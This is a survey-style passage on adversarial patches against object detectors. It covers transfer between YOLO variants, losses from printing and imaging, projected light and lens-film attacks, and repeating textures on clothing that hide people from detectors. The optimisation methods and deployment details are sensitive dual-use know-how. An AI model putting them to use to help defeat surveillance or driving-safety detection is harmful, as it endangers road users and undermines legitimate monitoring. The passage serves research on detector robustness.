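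They also tested seven earlier patterns made on YOLOv2, which had succeeded against that detector in 40% to 69% of cases. With six of these patterns, small versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 still found at least 92% of the people. The seventh lowered the detection rate to 83% on YOLOv8 and 86% on YOLOv10. The new pattern lowered it to 64% on YOLOv8 but only to 92% on YOLOv12. A patch that works on many people may therefore stop working when the camera's owner updates the software.

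Yan and colleagues report much stronger transfer for their pedestrian patches. They tested patches from eight detectors on all eight, but their table and their text disagree about which axis shows the detector under attack. If the text is right, the detector under attack affects the result more than the detector the patch came from. Patches from all eight detectors leave YOLOv2 with an AP of at most 1.2% on the Inria images, and leave Faster R-CNN with 28% to 44%. If the table's heading is right, the YOLOv2 patch reduces every detector's AP to almost zero, including detectors whose own patches are far less effective. The comparison has no plain control patch.

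A change of dataset can also weaken a patch. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* notes that researchers usually make patches on images about 600 pixels across, while images in driving datasets are 1,200 pixels or more and pedestrians take up less of the frame. Its method corrects for this and, under its strict zero-overlap rule, reached success rates of up to 52% on unseen detectors and up to 54% on unseen datasets.

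### Why one pattern can work in many scenes

Experiments have established that universal patterns exist, but why they exist is less certain. The most developed explanation, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, concerns faint noise that fools classifiers. For each of many photographs, they computed the smallest change that would alter the label. Most of these changes lay close to a small set of shared directions, which may explain why a single pattern can work on many photographs.

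To test whether the shared directions matter, they added a random combination of the 100 most important ones to new images. This fooled the classifier on 38% of the images, compared with 10% for random noise of the same strength and 85% for the optimised universal pattern. They proposed that the shared directions partly explain why universal patterns exist, and the test supports this.

Their universal noise was also about 40 times as strong as noise fitted to one image. They measured strength as the length of $v$, treated as a vector of pixel changes, and allowed a length of 2,000. They chose that limit rather than finding the smallest length that would work. By their formula, the smallest fitted change has a length of roughly 50 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image.

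*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later derived conditions under which such patterns must exist and checked those conditions on deep networks. It also describes a method by other researchers that needed only 64 images.

None of the detector studies above repeats these measurements for patches. Patches also have an advantage that may matter more, which is that they replace part of the scene instead of adding faint noise to it. The network therefore receives nearly the same pixels from that area in every picture, and its early layers should compute nearly the same features there, whatever the background. This follows from how patches work, but no experiment here measures how much of the effect it explains.

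Some evidence suggests that patches exploit weaknesses shared by related detectors. Bayer and colleagues passed their patches through an unrelated image classifier and found that patches made using the same group of models tended to produce similar features. This is consistent with *AdvSerial*, which found stronger transfer within the YOLO family, but the similarity doesn't prove that the detectors share a specific weakness.

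### Fitting a patch to each image

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* instead makes a new patch for every photograph. The attacker sees only the detector's scores. The method keeps a running estimate of which positions in the picture are promising, tries small random changes to the patch there, and repeatedly adjusts the patch towards the changes that lower the score. It enlarges the patch only when progress stalls.

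An attack counted as successful if confidence in the picture's highest-scoring class fell by at least 0.25 and ended at 0.10 or below. This happened on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The median patch for Faster R-CNN covered only 0.9% of the picture, compared with 5.8% for Pavlitskaya and colleagues' universal patches. The comparison favours the fitted patches, because the method tends to place them on or near an object and the results don't control for the effect of covering it. Pavlitskaya and colleagues were also trying to suppress every object, not just one class.

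Fitting an attack to each image also takes new queries to the detector for every image. The paper gives two different medians for YOLOv5, 49 queries per image in one place and 1,079 in another. It cites about 110,000 queries for an earlier universal patch made from scores alone. At 1,079 queries per image, the universal patch would need fewer queries in total after about 100 images, or a little over three seconds of video at 30 frames per second. At 49 queries per image, that would take about 2,200 images.

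A printed pattern can't change from frame to frame. When a patch optimised for one bottle was printed, YOLOv5 labelled that bottle a chair in one photograph and a television in another. On two other bottles, the detector still reported a bottle, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, though it placed the box badly. Four photographs are too few to establish a success rate, but neither result on the new bottles would have counted as a success under the paper's rule for digital tests.

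## What printing, distance and cameras do to a patch

A digital test pastes a patch's exact colours into a photograph, but a printer, a camera and several pieces of software alter a printed patch before it reaches the detector. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured how much less effective patches became when printed. They tested a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, using one existing attack on YOLOv3 and another on Faster R-CNN. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patches pasted in digitally and 0.90 with the same patches printed as stickers.

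Less than a quarter of the digital drop therefore remained. The camera was half a metre away and the printer was an industrial model costing about $35,000, so neither long distance nor cheap printing can explain the loss. The choice of attack may explain some of it, because one of the two was DPATCH, which Liu and colleagues had tested only digitally.

### From the image file to the detector

Printer inks can't reproduce every colour that a file can contain. Very bright or saturated colours come out duller, so areas that differed strongly in the file differ less on paper. If the patch is on a shirt, a fold hides part of the pattern and pushes other parts closer together. Glossy paper can reflect a lamp or the sky.

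Viewed at 60 degrees from straight ahead, a patch looks half as wide, so the camera records its pattern in half as many columns of pixels. Lighting changes the brightness and tint of every colour, and a shadow may darken only half of the patch.

The lens blurs fine detail, especially if the patch is moving or out of focus. Most cameras record only one of three colours at each point on the sensor and estimate the other two from neighbouring points. The camera's software then adjusts the colour balance, removes noise and sharpens edges. Compression discards small variations in colour that people hardly notice but the patch may depend on. The detector's software usually then shrinks the picture to a fixed size, which merges neighbouring pixels.

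Biton and colleagues compared pasted and printed patches using three cameras and found that 99.34% of pixels differed on average. This figure overstates the difference because it counts even the smallest change in a pixel. When they photographed an unchanging scene every 30 seconds, 78% of pixels differed between successive photographs. The largest change in any pixel, a more informative measure, averaged 221 brightness levels out of 255 between pasted and printed patches and 75 between successive photographs. Slight misalignment of the patches could account for part of the 221-level difference.

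### How many pixels a patch fills

Suppose a camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide and has a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees. A flat object of width $w$, facing the camera at distance $d$, then has a width in pixels of

$$n=\frac{1920/2}{\tan 30^\circ}\cdot\frac{w}{d}\approx 1663\,\frac{w}{d}$$

A patch 40 cm wide, like the cardboard square that Thys and colleagues used, is 133 pixels wide in the camera image at 5 metres and 33 pixels wide at 20 metres. If the detector shrinks the image to 640 pixels across, the patch is 44 pixels wide at 5 metres, or about 2,000 pixels in total, and 11 pixels wide at 20 metres, or about 120 in total.

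At 20 metres, each remaining pixel covers about 3.6 cm of the cardboard, so detail smaller than that is lost however good the printer was. A camera with more pixels doesn't help the attacker if the software still shrinks its picture to 640 pixels wide, but a lens with a narrower field of view does.

### Simulating the losses in advance

Attackers try to account for these losses when optimising the patch, mainly through expectation over transformation (EOT), which applies random changes to it. Athalye and colleagues, who introduced the method, also applied it to solid objects by treating the rendering of a three-dimensional model as one of the changes.

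EOT relies on the simulated changes covering what the camera will see, and the usual ranges are modest. For T-shirt patches, *DAP* (2023) rotates the pattern by up to 20 degrees and varies its contrast by up to 20% and its brightness by up to 10% of the full scale. A deep shadow or a view from the side would be outside these ranges.

Yuan and Zhang tested which simulated changes help a patch work from different viewpoints. They reconstructed real scenes in three dimensions from photographs, inserted patches designed to make a classifier output a chosen class, and rendered the scenes from many viewpoints. Patches made without EOT had almost no effect away from the view used to make them. Simulating changes of perspective, rotation and scale restored most of the effect, but simulating only blur, noise and compression left success close to zero. Very large changes gave no consistent gain over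 large ones.

A second measure is the total-variation penalty, which discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels because a camera may not record them accurately:

$$TV(P)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{h_{ij}^2+v_{ij}^2}$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the difference between a pixel and its neighbour to the right, and $v_{ij}$ is the difference between that pixel and the one below it. In a row of four pixels, the values 0, 1, 0, 1 have a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 have a total variation of 1. Both rows are half black and half white, but blurring turns the first into nearly even grey and leaves the second recognisable.

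Making a patch too smooth weakens its effect on the detector. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the weight of the smoothness penalty for patches placed around cars in overhead images. The patch lowered the cars' objectness by 33% without the penalty, by 81% at a weight of 1 and by 47% at a weight of 40, which made the pattern almost a single colour.

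These tests were digital, so better printing can't explain the improvement. Wu and colleagues attribute it to how software shrinks a patch when pasting it onto a picture. Some of the patch's pixels are almost never used, so the optimisation leaves them unchanged. A small smoothness penalty moves their values closer to those of neighbouring pixels.

A printability term, also called the non-printability score, adds up the distance from each pixel's colour $p_{ij}$ to the nearest colour in a set $C$ of printable ones:

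$$NPS(P)=\sum_{i,j}\min_{c\in C}\lVert p_{ij}-c\rVert$$

Thys and colleagues minimised this term together with total variation and the highest objectness score. The term assumes that the colours in $C$ match those the attacker's printer produces, and it doesn't account for how the camera changes them. Yuan and Zhang found that changing its weight made little difference in their rendered scenes. Rendering involves no printer, so this shows that the restriction barely weakens the attack, but not that it helps a patch work once printed.

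Attackers also paste the patch onto each detected person during optimisation, as Thys and colleagues did. This assumes that the real patch will be flat, roughly facing the camera and in the expected place on the body.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DePatch* that damage to one small part of a patch can disable all of it. They divide the pattern into blocks and randomly erase some of them during optimisation, so that the patch's effect depends less on any one block.

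### Posters, paper dolls and shirts

Wu and colleagues tested ten printed posters at 15 places. They photographed each poster four times at each place, from two distances and with the poster held at two heights. Photographs of people without posters brought the total to 630.

Four posters showed patches that had performed well in digital tests, and three showed variants of the YOLOv2 patch. The other three were controls: a white sheet, part of a Seurat painting that resembles the YOLOv2 patch, and the YOLOv2 patch upside down. The pattern does poorly upside down, so a person has to hold the poster the right way up for it to work well.

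The trained posters worked, but less well than in digital tests. Patches that were stronger digitally were generally stronger in print too, and the YOLOv2 patch lowered average precision (AP) the most. One version of Faster R-CNN lost only a little accuracy. FCOS was the most vulnerable detector. It has no template boxes, and Wu and colleagues had never used it to make a patch. The control posters didn't fool FCOS, so covering part of the person doesn't fully explain the effect.

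Wu and colleagues made one variant of their YOLOv2 patch with no random changes except resizing. It lowered AP less than the standard version did, but the two were closer in success rate. EOT therefore helped less here than in Yuan and Zhang's tests, probably because Wu and colleagues optimised on 10,000 photographs of different people, which already provided a lot of variety, whereas Yuan and Zhang started from a single view.

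To find out where the rest of the effect was lost, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls". They printed 20 photographs, laid separately printed patches on the people in them, and photographed the result. They had three suspects:

- The camera's processing, compression and limited resolution might damage the pattern.
- Digital pasting might leave artificial edges around a patch that help the attack.
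- Large prints might differ from the file in colour and texture.

The dolls fooled YOLOv2 only slightly more often than the full-size posters did. Since the small prints were faithful copies, Wu and colleagues concluded that patches lose effectiveness mainly during imaging.

The experiment is good evidence that large-format printing isn't the main cause, but it doesn't isolate the camera's effect. A photographed doll has no artificial edges either, so if such edges help digital attacks, the doll tests would have lost that advantage too.

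Biton and colleagues instead projected patches onto objects and adjusted the patterns using photographs from the real camera, so each step of the optimisation included the camera's effects. Their patches for YOLOv3 lowered its confidence in a stop sign to 0 and in a model car to 0.16. Printed stickers made by the usual digital method left these at 1.00 and 0.96. A pattern can evidently still fool a detector when seen through a camera if the attacker optimises it for that exact scene. However, the projector also removed the printing step and cast light around the patch, so the comparison doesn't show how much the camera alone matters.

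Wu and colleagues then printed eight designs on shirts and took 360 photographs at ten places, from the front and back and at two distances, including some of the person in ordinary clothes. Shirts with the YOLOv2 pattern evaded YOLOv2 about half the time but transferred poorly to other detectors. Smaller patterns worked less well than larger ones, while repeating the pattern across the whole shirt did not make it less effective. FCOS, the detector most vulnerable to the posters, was quite robust to the shirts, possibly because the shirts look more like the clothing in its training images.

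A patch optimised with simulated cloth folds did worse than the standard one on shirts, on flat posters and in digital tests, which suggests that the extra distortions made it harder to find a strong pattern.

Other researchers have had better results with simulated folds, including the earlier T-shirt study that reached 57%. In a digital test in *DAP*, creases raised YOLOv3's AP from 32.6% to 37.7% with the new patch, but from 34.9% to 77.4% with an older one. The paper's printed test is less convincing, because crumpling lowered both patches' success rates by 10 percentage points. On YOLOv3-tiny, a smaller model, the new patch fell from 75% to 65% and the older one from 30% to 20%. The new patch was stronger overall in that test but no better at withstanding creases.

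### Pasted patches and real viewing angles

Yuan and Zhang checked their reconstructions against printed patches on seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took about 305 photographs per object. For each camera position, they also pasted a flat patch into the picture, adjusted to the viewpoint, as many digital tests do. The table shows how often each version produced the attacker's chosen label:

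| Distance | Angle | Printed | Pasted | 3D reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
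| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The overall success rates for printed and pasted patches look similar only because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. At close range and steep angles, the pasted patch succeeded 60% of the time and the printed one almost never. Beyond 3 metres, the printed patch succeeded more often than the pasted one. The steep angle alone doesn't explain the near-zero result, since printed patches did very well at steep angles between 1 and 3 metres. The mix of objects in each group may have differed.

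The physical test used an image classifier, so these rates don't apply directly to detectors. Yuan and Zhang tested the detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR only in rendered scenes. In those scenes, patches on roadside signs became less effective as the view moved away from the original one. The effect fell faster in some directions than in others because a car always passes a sign on the same side. The reconstructions are least reliable beyond 3 metres, which is where most of a car's approach to a sign takes place. At those distances, they overestimated the printed patch's success by about 15 to 17 percentage points.

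### Cars seen from above

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains a rare comparison of digital and printed patches in the same places. The researchers tried to hide cars from a YOLOv3 model trained on overhead images. They filmed a street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. One patch, 119 by 84 cm, lay on the car's roof. Another was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 cm wide.

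The table shows how much of a car's normal objectness score remained. The digital figures are averages over many cars, and the printed ones are ranges over up to three cars and different conditions:

| Patch and place | Random pattern, digital | Trained patch, digital | Trained patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, street | 71% | 29% | 20–34% |
| Strips, street | 78% | 19% | 43–75% |
| Roof, car park | 49% | 12% | 21–75% |

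On the street, the roof patch worked almost as well in print as it did digitally. The strips were more effective than the roof patch digitally but less effective in print. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it. The physical results in their paper come from Du and colleagues, so they don't independently confirm the finding.

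The car park results are harder to interpret. A random pattern added digitally halved the scores, and the printed patch did no better on two of the three cars. Du and colleagues didn't film a printed control patch, so the effect on those two cars may come just from covering the roof. They had also optimised their patches on hundreds of images of the same street and car park, which favours the attacker.

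They also tried simulating snow, rain and fog during optimisation, but this weakened the patches, even on test images with simulated weather. Woo and Lee reached the same conclusion from their own digital tests. Yet in all six of their comparisons, the detector's mAP was lower with the patches made using simulated weather, which suggests those patches were stronger. The effect of simulating weather seems to depend on whether it is measured by objectness or by final detections.

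### Distance, and tests that flatter a patch

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested a printed patch in 540 iPhone photos. The detector's AP rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres, so the patch was most effective at close range.

Distance also makes people harder to detect even without a patch. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports tests with cut-out figures in which the effect of trained patches tended to fade with distance, but detection also fell for figures with a random patch or none. The number of missed people could therefore rise with distance even as the trained pattern contributed less.

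When Biton and colleagues projected patches onto a model car, the median drop in the detector's confidence was 0.65% at half a metre, 16% at one metre and 77% at one and a half metres. Any farther away, the detector didn't find the car even without a patch. Measuring the drop so close to the detector's own limit can make the patch look more effective than it is.

Yan and colleagues tested a printed patch 24 cm square on pedestrians at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination. The patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. They interpret this as robustness to distance, but 1.5 metres was the farthest they tried, and few street or surveillance cameras are that close to the people they film.

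With the camera from the earlier example, such a patch at 1.5 metres would be 89 pixels wide after shrinking, eight times as wide as the 40 cm patch at 20 metres. The picture would also show less than a metre of the person's height, so the patch would cover much of the visible part of their body. In *DAP*'s digital tests, doubling the patch's scale relative to the person's box from 0.3 to 0.6 was alone enough to cut YOLOv3-tiny's AP from 59% to 6.5%.

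A driving test in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* covered a more realistic range. A camera approached from 20 metres away towards a pedestrian with an A4 print of the patch on their chest. The detector failed to find the person with the patch, but found them with over 0.9 confidence when they held a blank sheet instead. The blank sheet serves as a control, which strengthens the evidence, but the pedestrian stood still and faced the camera throughout.

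The share of a patch's digital effect that survives printing ranges from less than a quarter in Biton and colleagues' sticker tests to nearly all for the roof patch on the street. Shapira and colleagues' patch also lost nothing on toy cars, while Eykholt and colleagues' stop signs worked less well outdoors than indoors. A patch is most likely to keep its digital strength if it is large in the picture, flat and seen from the front, and if the attacker optimised it on the same scene and detector. A digital success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a small patch on clothing will work when filmed from across a street by an unfamiliar camera.

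## Is one patch on the object the right model of a physical attacker?

Most physical patch experiments assume the same kind of attacker: someone who prints one pattern, fixes it to the object that the detector should get wrong, and leaves it there. Yuan and Zhang call this a common way to deploy a patch. They limit their own framework to it, leaving out changing displays, three-dimensional objects and surfaces that bend. This is a threat model, meaning a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The argument for it has five steps:

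- The attacker controls surfaces in the scene, not the pixels of the image.
- They must choose the pattern before they know what the camera will record, so the pattern has to be universal.
- The surface most certain to be in view together with the target is the target itself.
- A patch on the target moves with it and shrinks with it, so it always covers the same share of it.
- One print is cheap, and the attacker can use it again and again.

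For each of these plausible steps, researchers have built an attack that doesn't rely on it, or at least found a case where it fails.

### Control of surfaces, and a patch on the lens

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, a survey of 94 attacks, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) consider it more realistic to assume that an attacker controls objects and surroundings than that they control a system's sensors or data. That assumption rules out faint noise over the whole frame, which Liu and colleagues also consider infeasible against webcams and self-driving cars. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, early researchers printed whole pictures containing such noise, and the effect survived when they photographed the prints. But the print supplied the camera's whole picture, which an attacker in a street can't arrange.

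An attacker who can reach the camera can still change the whole frame without touching the image data. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) printed eight blurry coloured ovals on a piece of transparent film about 15 by 8 mm and put it on a camera's lens. They wanted to hide every stop sign from YOLOv5 while leaving seven other kinds of object detectable.

An ordinary patch replaces the pixels behind it, but a translucent one mixes with them. If a pixel has the value $x$ and the film has the colour $\gamma$ at that point, the result is approximately

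$$x'=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,\gamma$$

where $\alpha$ is the film's opacity. In the main digital test $\alpha$ was at most 0.4, so at least 60% of every pixel still came from the scene. The table shows what happened when the researchers put printed films on a webcam and filmed a screen playing driving videos:

| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised ovals | 42.27% | 21.54% |
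| Random ovals | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

Random ovals hid about half as many stop signs as the optimised ones. If the optimised film also hid every sign that the random film did, its pattern hid about 27% of the signs that the detector could still find through the random film. In most scenes the detector found the sign, but very late, which would leave a car little time to react. The test used a real film but showed the road as a video on a 21-inch screen, so it gives little evidence about the effects of glare or changing daylight.

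This attack needs access to the lens, for example through the supply chain. Someone with that access could instead use a plain coloured film, which hid nearly everything. The advantage of the optimised ovals is that they are selective. A fault may not be obvious if the system misses only some stop signs, but it would be if the system suddenly missed 80% of all objects.

In *Adversarial Camera Patch*, Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues (2023) used a single translucent strip as a lens patch, with equipment that cost less than $7. They report success rates of 78% and 96% in two indoor tests and 88% outdoors. Neither method helps a person who wants to walk past a camera mounted out of reach, so the assumption about surfaces holds for that person.

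### Patterns that change: screens and projected light

A printed pattern is fixed before the camera arrives, but a screen can change its pattern to suit the camera's position. Hoory and colleagues mounted screens on a parked car. They had in mind a drone tracking a parked car and a truck driving past a speed camera. In either case, a system on the vehicle would have to locate the camera and switch to the pattern made for that angle. The researchers didn't build that system, and they switched the patterns by hand.

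Their results support using several screens more than switching between patterns. One screen on the back of the car, showing an unchanging pattern, kept YOLOv2 from reporting a car in 43% of frames. Adding a second screen on the side, still without switching, raised this to 74%. Both figures are for patterns that lower the product of objectness and class score. When the researchers switched between two such patterns during filming, the success rate fell to 68% overall, and from 90% to 12% when the car was seen from its left side.

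Patterns that lowered only the class score did benefit from one switch, which raised their success rate from 62% to 81% at the back of the car, but more switches made them much worse. Putting a pattern on each side of the car that the camera could see helped more dependably, and an attacker could also do that with two posters.

Projected light is arguably more flexible than a sticker. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) argue in *SLAP* that a sticker on a stop sign makes every passing car miss the sign, so it has the same effect as removing or covering the sign, and that it would also make passengers suspicious. A projector lets the attacker choose one vehicle, switch the pattern on as that vehicle approaches and leave nothing on the sign afterwards.

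Light can only add to the colours already there, so a projector can't turn a white letter black. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore shone 27 colours onto a real stop sign and filmed the results. They trained a small network that takes the colours of the surface and the light and predicts the colour a camera would record. They then optimised the projected image through this network and the detector together, which took less than ten minutes for YOLOv3.

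The attack depends heavily on how bright the surroundings are. At 120 lux (a measure of light per unit area, here a slightly dimmed lecture theatre), YOLOv3 missed the sign in over 99% of frames, at distances from 1 to 12 metres and angles up to 30 degrees. Mask R-CNN was more resistant at close range. The attack was much weaker against Mask R-CNN at 300 lux, and clearly weaker against YOLOv3 by 600 lux. The researchers put a clear sunrise or sunset at about 400 lux and a sunny day at about 18,000.

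They also drove towards the sign shortly before sunset, again at about 120 lux. Both detectors missed the sign in over 77% of frames between 18 and 7 metres, although both had worked well on the unaltered sign indoors. This is good evidence that the attack works at dusk, but the projector cost about $1,500 and stood two metres from the sign. The attack leaves no trace afterwards, but anyone passing while it is under way could see the equipment.

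Other light attacks have similar limits. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) lists lasers, shadows, reflected light and neon beams as ways to attack without touching the object. Tiliwalidi and colleagues note that sunlight interferes with laser pointers, that shadow attacks work poorly in low light, and that one projector method works only at night. They consider light attacks harder to notice than patches but less robust. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) adds that most light attacks were designed for specific applications such as traffic-sign recognition.

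Some projected patterns aren't universal in any sense. Biton and colleagues optimise theirs for one scene and assume that the object stays still, has a suitable surface and is in the projector's line of sight. They suggest parked cars and road signs as targets. *VIPA* (2026) describes its projector attack as the first to work across both viewpoints and models, but it targets classifiers, so there is little reason to expect projector attacks on detectors to do the same.

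"The pattern must be universal" is therefore true only of an attacker who can't respond to the camera, and even then it demands more than some attackers need. A sticker on one stop sign never has to work on another sign. It has to work on that sign from everywhere along a car's approach. Yuan and Zhang call the set of conditions in which a fixed patch succeeds its operational envelope:

$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta \mid S(\theta)=1\}$$

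Here $\theta$ is one viewing condition, such as a distance, an angle and a camera setting, $\Theta$ is the set of all viewing conditions that could occur, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds. For the sticker, $\Theta$ covers the conditions along one stretch of road, while for a shirt it covers those everywhere the wearer might go. The shirt therefore has to be much more universal than the sticker.

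### Patches placed away from the target

An attacker who has only a printed pattern still doesn't have to put it on the target, because a detector also responds to context. Liu and colleagues' DPATCH was the first well-known attempt to use this. They placed a 40-by-40-pixel square in the top left corner of the picture, usually well away from the objects, and optimised it to make the detector report the patch and nothing else. They report that it reduced YOLO's mAP from 65.7% to 0, although their own figures for the 20 classes average 3.4%. They also found that the patch worked wherever they put it, and concluded that it was very practical for real-world attacks.

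Lee and Kolter found that DPatch contained out-of-range colours, so nobody could have printed it. Each colour channel in an image runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Without a limit, a pixel's values can drift to 7 or −3, far brighter than white or darker than black. No ink or screen can produce such values, and no camera can record them. A neural network will still process them, and a large enough value can outweigh those around it.

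Lee and Kolter also changed the objective. Let $L$ be the detector's training error, which is small when its output matches a given answer. DPATCH minimises the error for a false answer in which the patch is the only object:

$$\min_P\;\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f(A(x,P,t)),\,y_{\text{patch}}\big)\big]$$

Lee and Kolter instead maximise the error for the true answer:

$$\max_P\;\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f(A(x,P,t)),\,y_{\text{true}}\big)\big]$$

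DPATCH's objective and Lee and Kolter's reward different things, though they look almost equivalent. The patch's centre lies in a single cell of YOLO's grid. Once the detector reports the patch there, it has nearly satisfied DPATCH's objective, and it incurs only a small penalty for reporting the other objects as well. Lee and Kolter often saw the detector find the patch with high confidence and still detect everything else. In their own objective, every cell that contains a real object contributes to the error, which is highest when the detector misses all the objects.

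They tested both methods on YOLOv3 with COCO images. The table gives the mAP:

| Patch | Unlimited colours, fixed corner | Valid colours, random position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| DPATCH | 9.2 | 39.6 |
| Lee and Kolter's | 0.25 | 13.8 |

Lee and Kolter report that DPATCH did only marginally better than a random image when limited to valid colours. The tests on the right of the table also varied the patch's position, size, angle and brightness, which may explain some of the loss. Either way, a patch with printable colours that touches none of the objects can remove most of a detector's accuracy, at least in digital tests.

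The physical evidence is thinner, since Lee and Kolter show example frames but give no success rate. They printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam. It suppressed detections of other objects in view, even moving ones, as long as the patch stayed still. It had less effect on objects farther away. When they placed it at the side of the picture, they had to enlarge it to affect distant objects, and it failed against sufficiently confident detections.

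They suggest that a well-designed sign on the sidewalk could make a self-driving car miss every pedestrian, vehicle and road sign. But the sign would have to be large to match their patches, which were 80 to 120 pixels wide in an image 416 pixels wide, or 19% to 29% of its width. A camera with a 60-degree field of view sees a strip about 11.5 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres, so the sign would have to be between 2.2 and 3.3 metres wide to take up the same share. At 20 metres it would have to be twice as wide. A smaller sign might still have some effect, but we can't tell how much from their experiments.

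### Constant relative size, and people who turn around

The sidewalk sign has a second problem, which explains much of the appeal of putting the patch on the target. If the patch is $w_p$ wide at distance $d_p$, and the target is $w_o$ wide at distance $d_o$, the patch's width in the picture relative to the target's is

$$r=\frac{w_p}{w_o}\cdot\frac{d_o}{d_p}$$

When the patch is on the target, both are the same distance from the camera, so the distances cancel out. A 40 cm patch on a person 50 cm wide has $r = 0.8$ at both 5 metres and 50 metres.

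Now suppose a sign one metre wide stands beside the road, 10 metres before a pedestrian. When the car is 40 metres from the pedestrian, $r$ is 2 × 40/30 ≈ 2.7. At 15 metres, it is 2 × 15/5 = 6. The sign is strongest just before the car passes it. The detector then has the last 10 metres to find the pedestrian with no patch in view. An attacker could put the sign level with the pedestrian instead, but it would then have to be very large.

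Current methods optimise the patch at a constant size relative to the object. Zhu and colleagues, for example, paste theirs at the centre of each detected object. The ratio stays constant only while the target faces the camera, and even then a distant patch can have too few pixels to work.

When the object is a person, the bigger difficulty is that the wearer turns. A camera to one side captures only a distorted piece of the patch, which may have no effect on its own. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* calls this the segment-missing problem. Repeating the patch across the garment doesn't fully solve it, because the camera then captures pieces of several copies.

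The researchers' solution was a texture that works wherever it is cut. They trained a network that can generate cloth patterns of any size so that any piece of its output would lower the detector's confidence. Then they searched for a small unit to repeat across the cloth. During this search they treated the unit's left edge as joined to its right edge and its top to its bottom, so the optimisation also covered pieces that cross a seam between two copies.

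They had a tailor make clothes from the printed cloth. Three people wore each garment and turned slowly in a full circle two metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. The table compares YOLOv2's AP for people in this test with its AP in a digital test, where the researchers pasted each pattern flat onto photographs:

| Pattern | Digital AP | AP on turning people |
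|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| Thys and colleagues' patch | 0.352 | 0.995 |
| The same patch, repeated | 0.827 | 0.996 |
| Texture that works in any piece | 0.362 | 0.359 |

In digital tests, the single patch and the texture were equally effective. On people who turned around, the patch had almost no effect on AP, while the texture remained just as effective. The patch worked when the wearer faced the camera, so testing only from the front would not have shown the difference.

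Garments with more cloth also worked better. Averaged over nine detection thresholds, the success rate was 89% for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt, compared with 9% for random colours. All the garments worked less well at longer distances and from the side, where the camera sees less of them. The texture transferred only moderately to other detectors.

This result is the strongest evidence here against the *one patch* part of the model, but it supports the rest, because the texture is still a fixed, printed, universal pattern on the target itself. *PBCAT* (2025) describes the same development in attacks on person detectors, from a single patch to repeating textures and then to clothing that resembles ordinary camouflage.

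It also weakens the argument from cost, since a tailored dress costs more than a sheet of paper, and a strip on a lens is cheaper than either. The main advantage of a print is that it needs no power supply, operator or line of sight from a hidden machine. It can work every day for months, unless someone replaces the detector with one it doesn't fool.

### Visibility, and what it costs to look natural

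A common objection is that people can see the patch. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) explains that patches look strange because they alter only a small area, so their pixels have to change much more than in an attack that spreads faint noise over the whole image.

How conspicuous a patch can be depends on who is looking. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sort attackers by what they are free to change. Some need only preserve the content of an image, some need an input that looks unsuspicious to a person, and some have no such limits. The researchers looked for a real system where an attacker would need a change indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone walking past an unattended camera can wear anything. If a guard is also watching, the pattern only has to pass for ordinary clothing,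 which often has bold patterns too.

For attackers who do need to blend in, researchers have made patches that look like ordinary pictures. A common method searches only among images that a generator trained on real photographs can produce. *Diffusion to Confusion* does this with a diffusion model, the type of generator behind many text-to-image systems. *AdvART* (2023) instead pushes the pattern towards a chosen artwork. *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, 2023) describes a method that doesn't need the detector's internals, which earlier methods mostly relied on.

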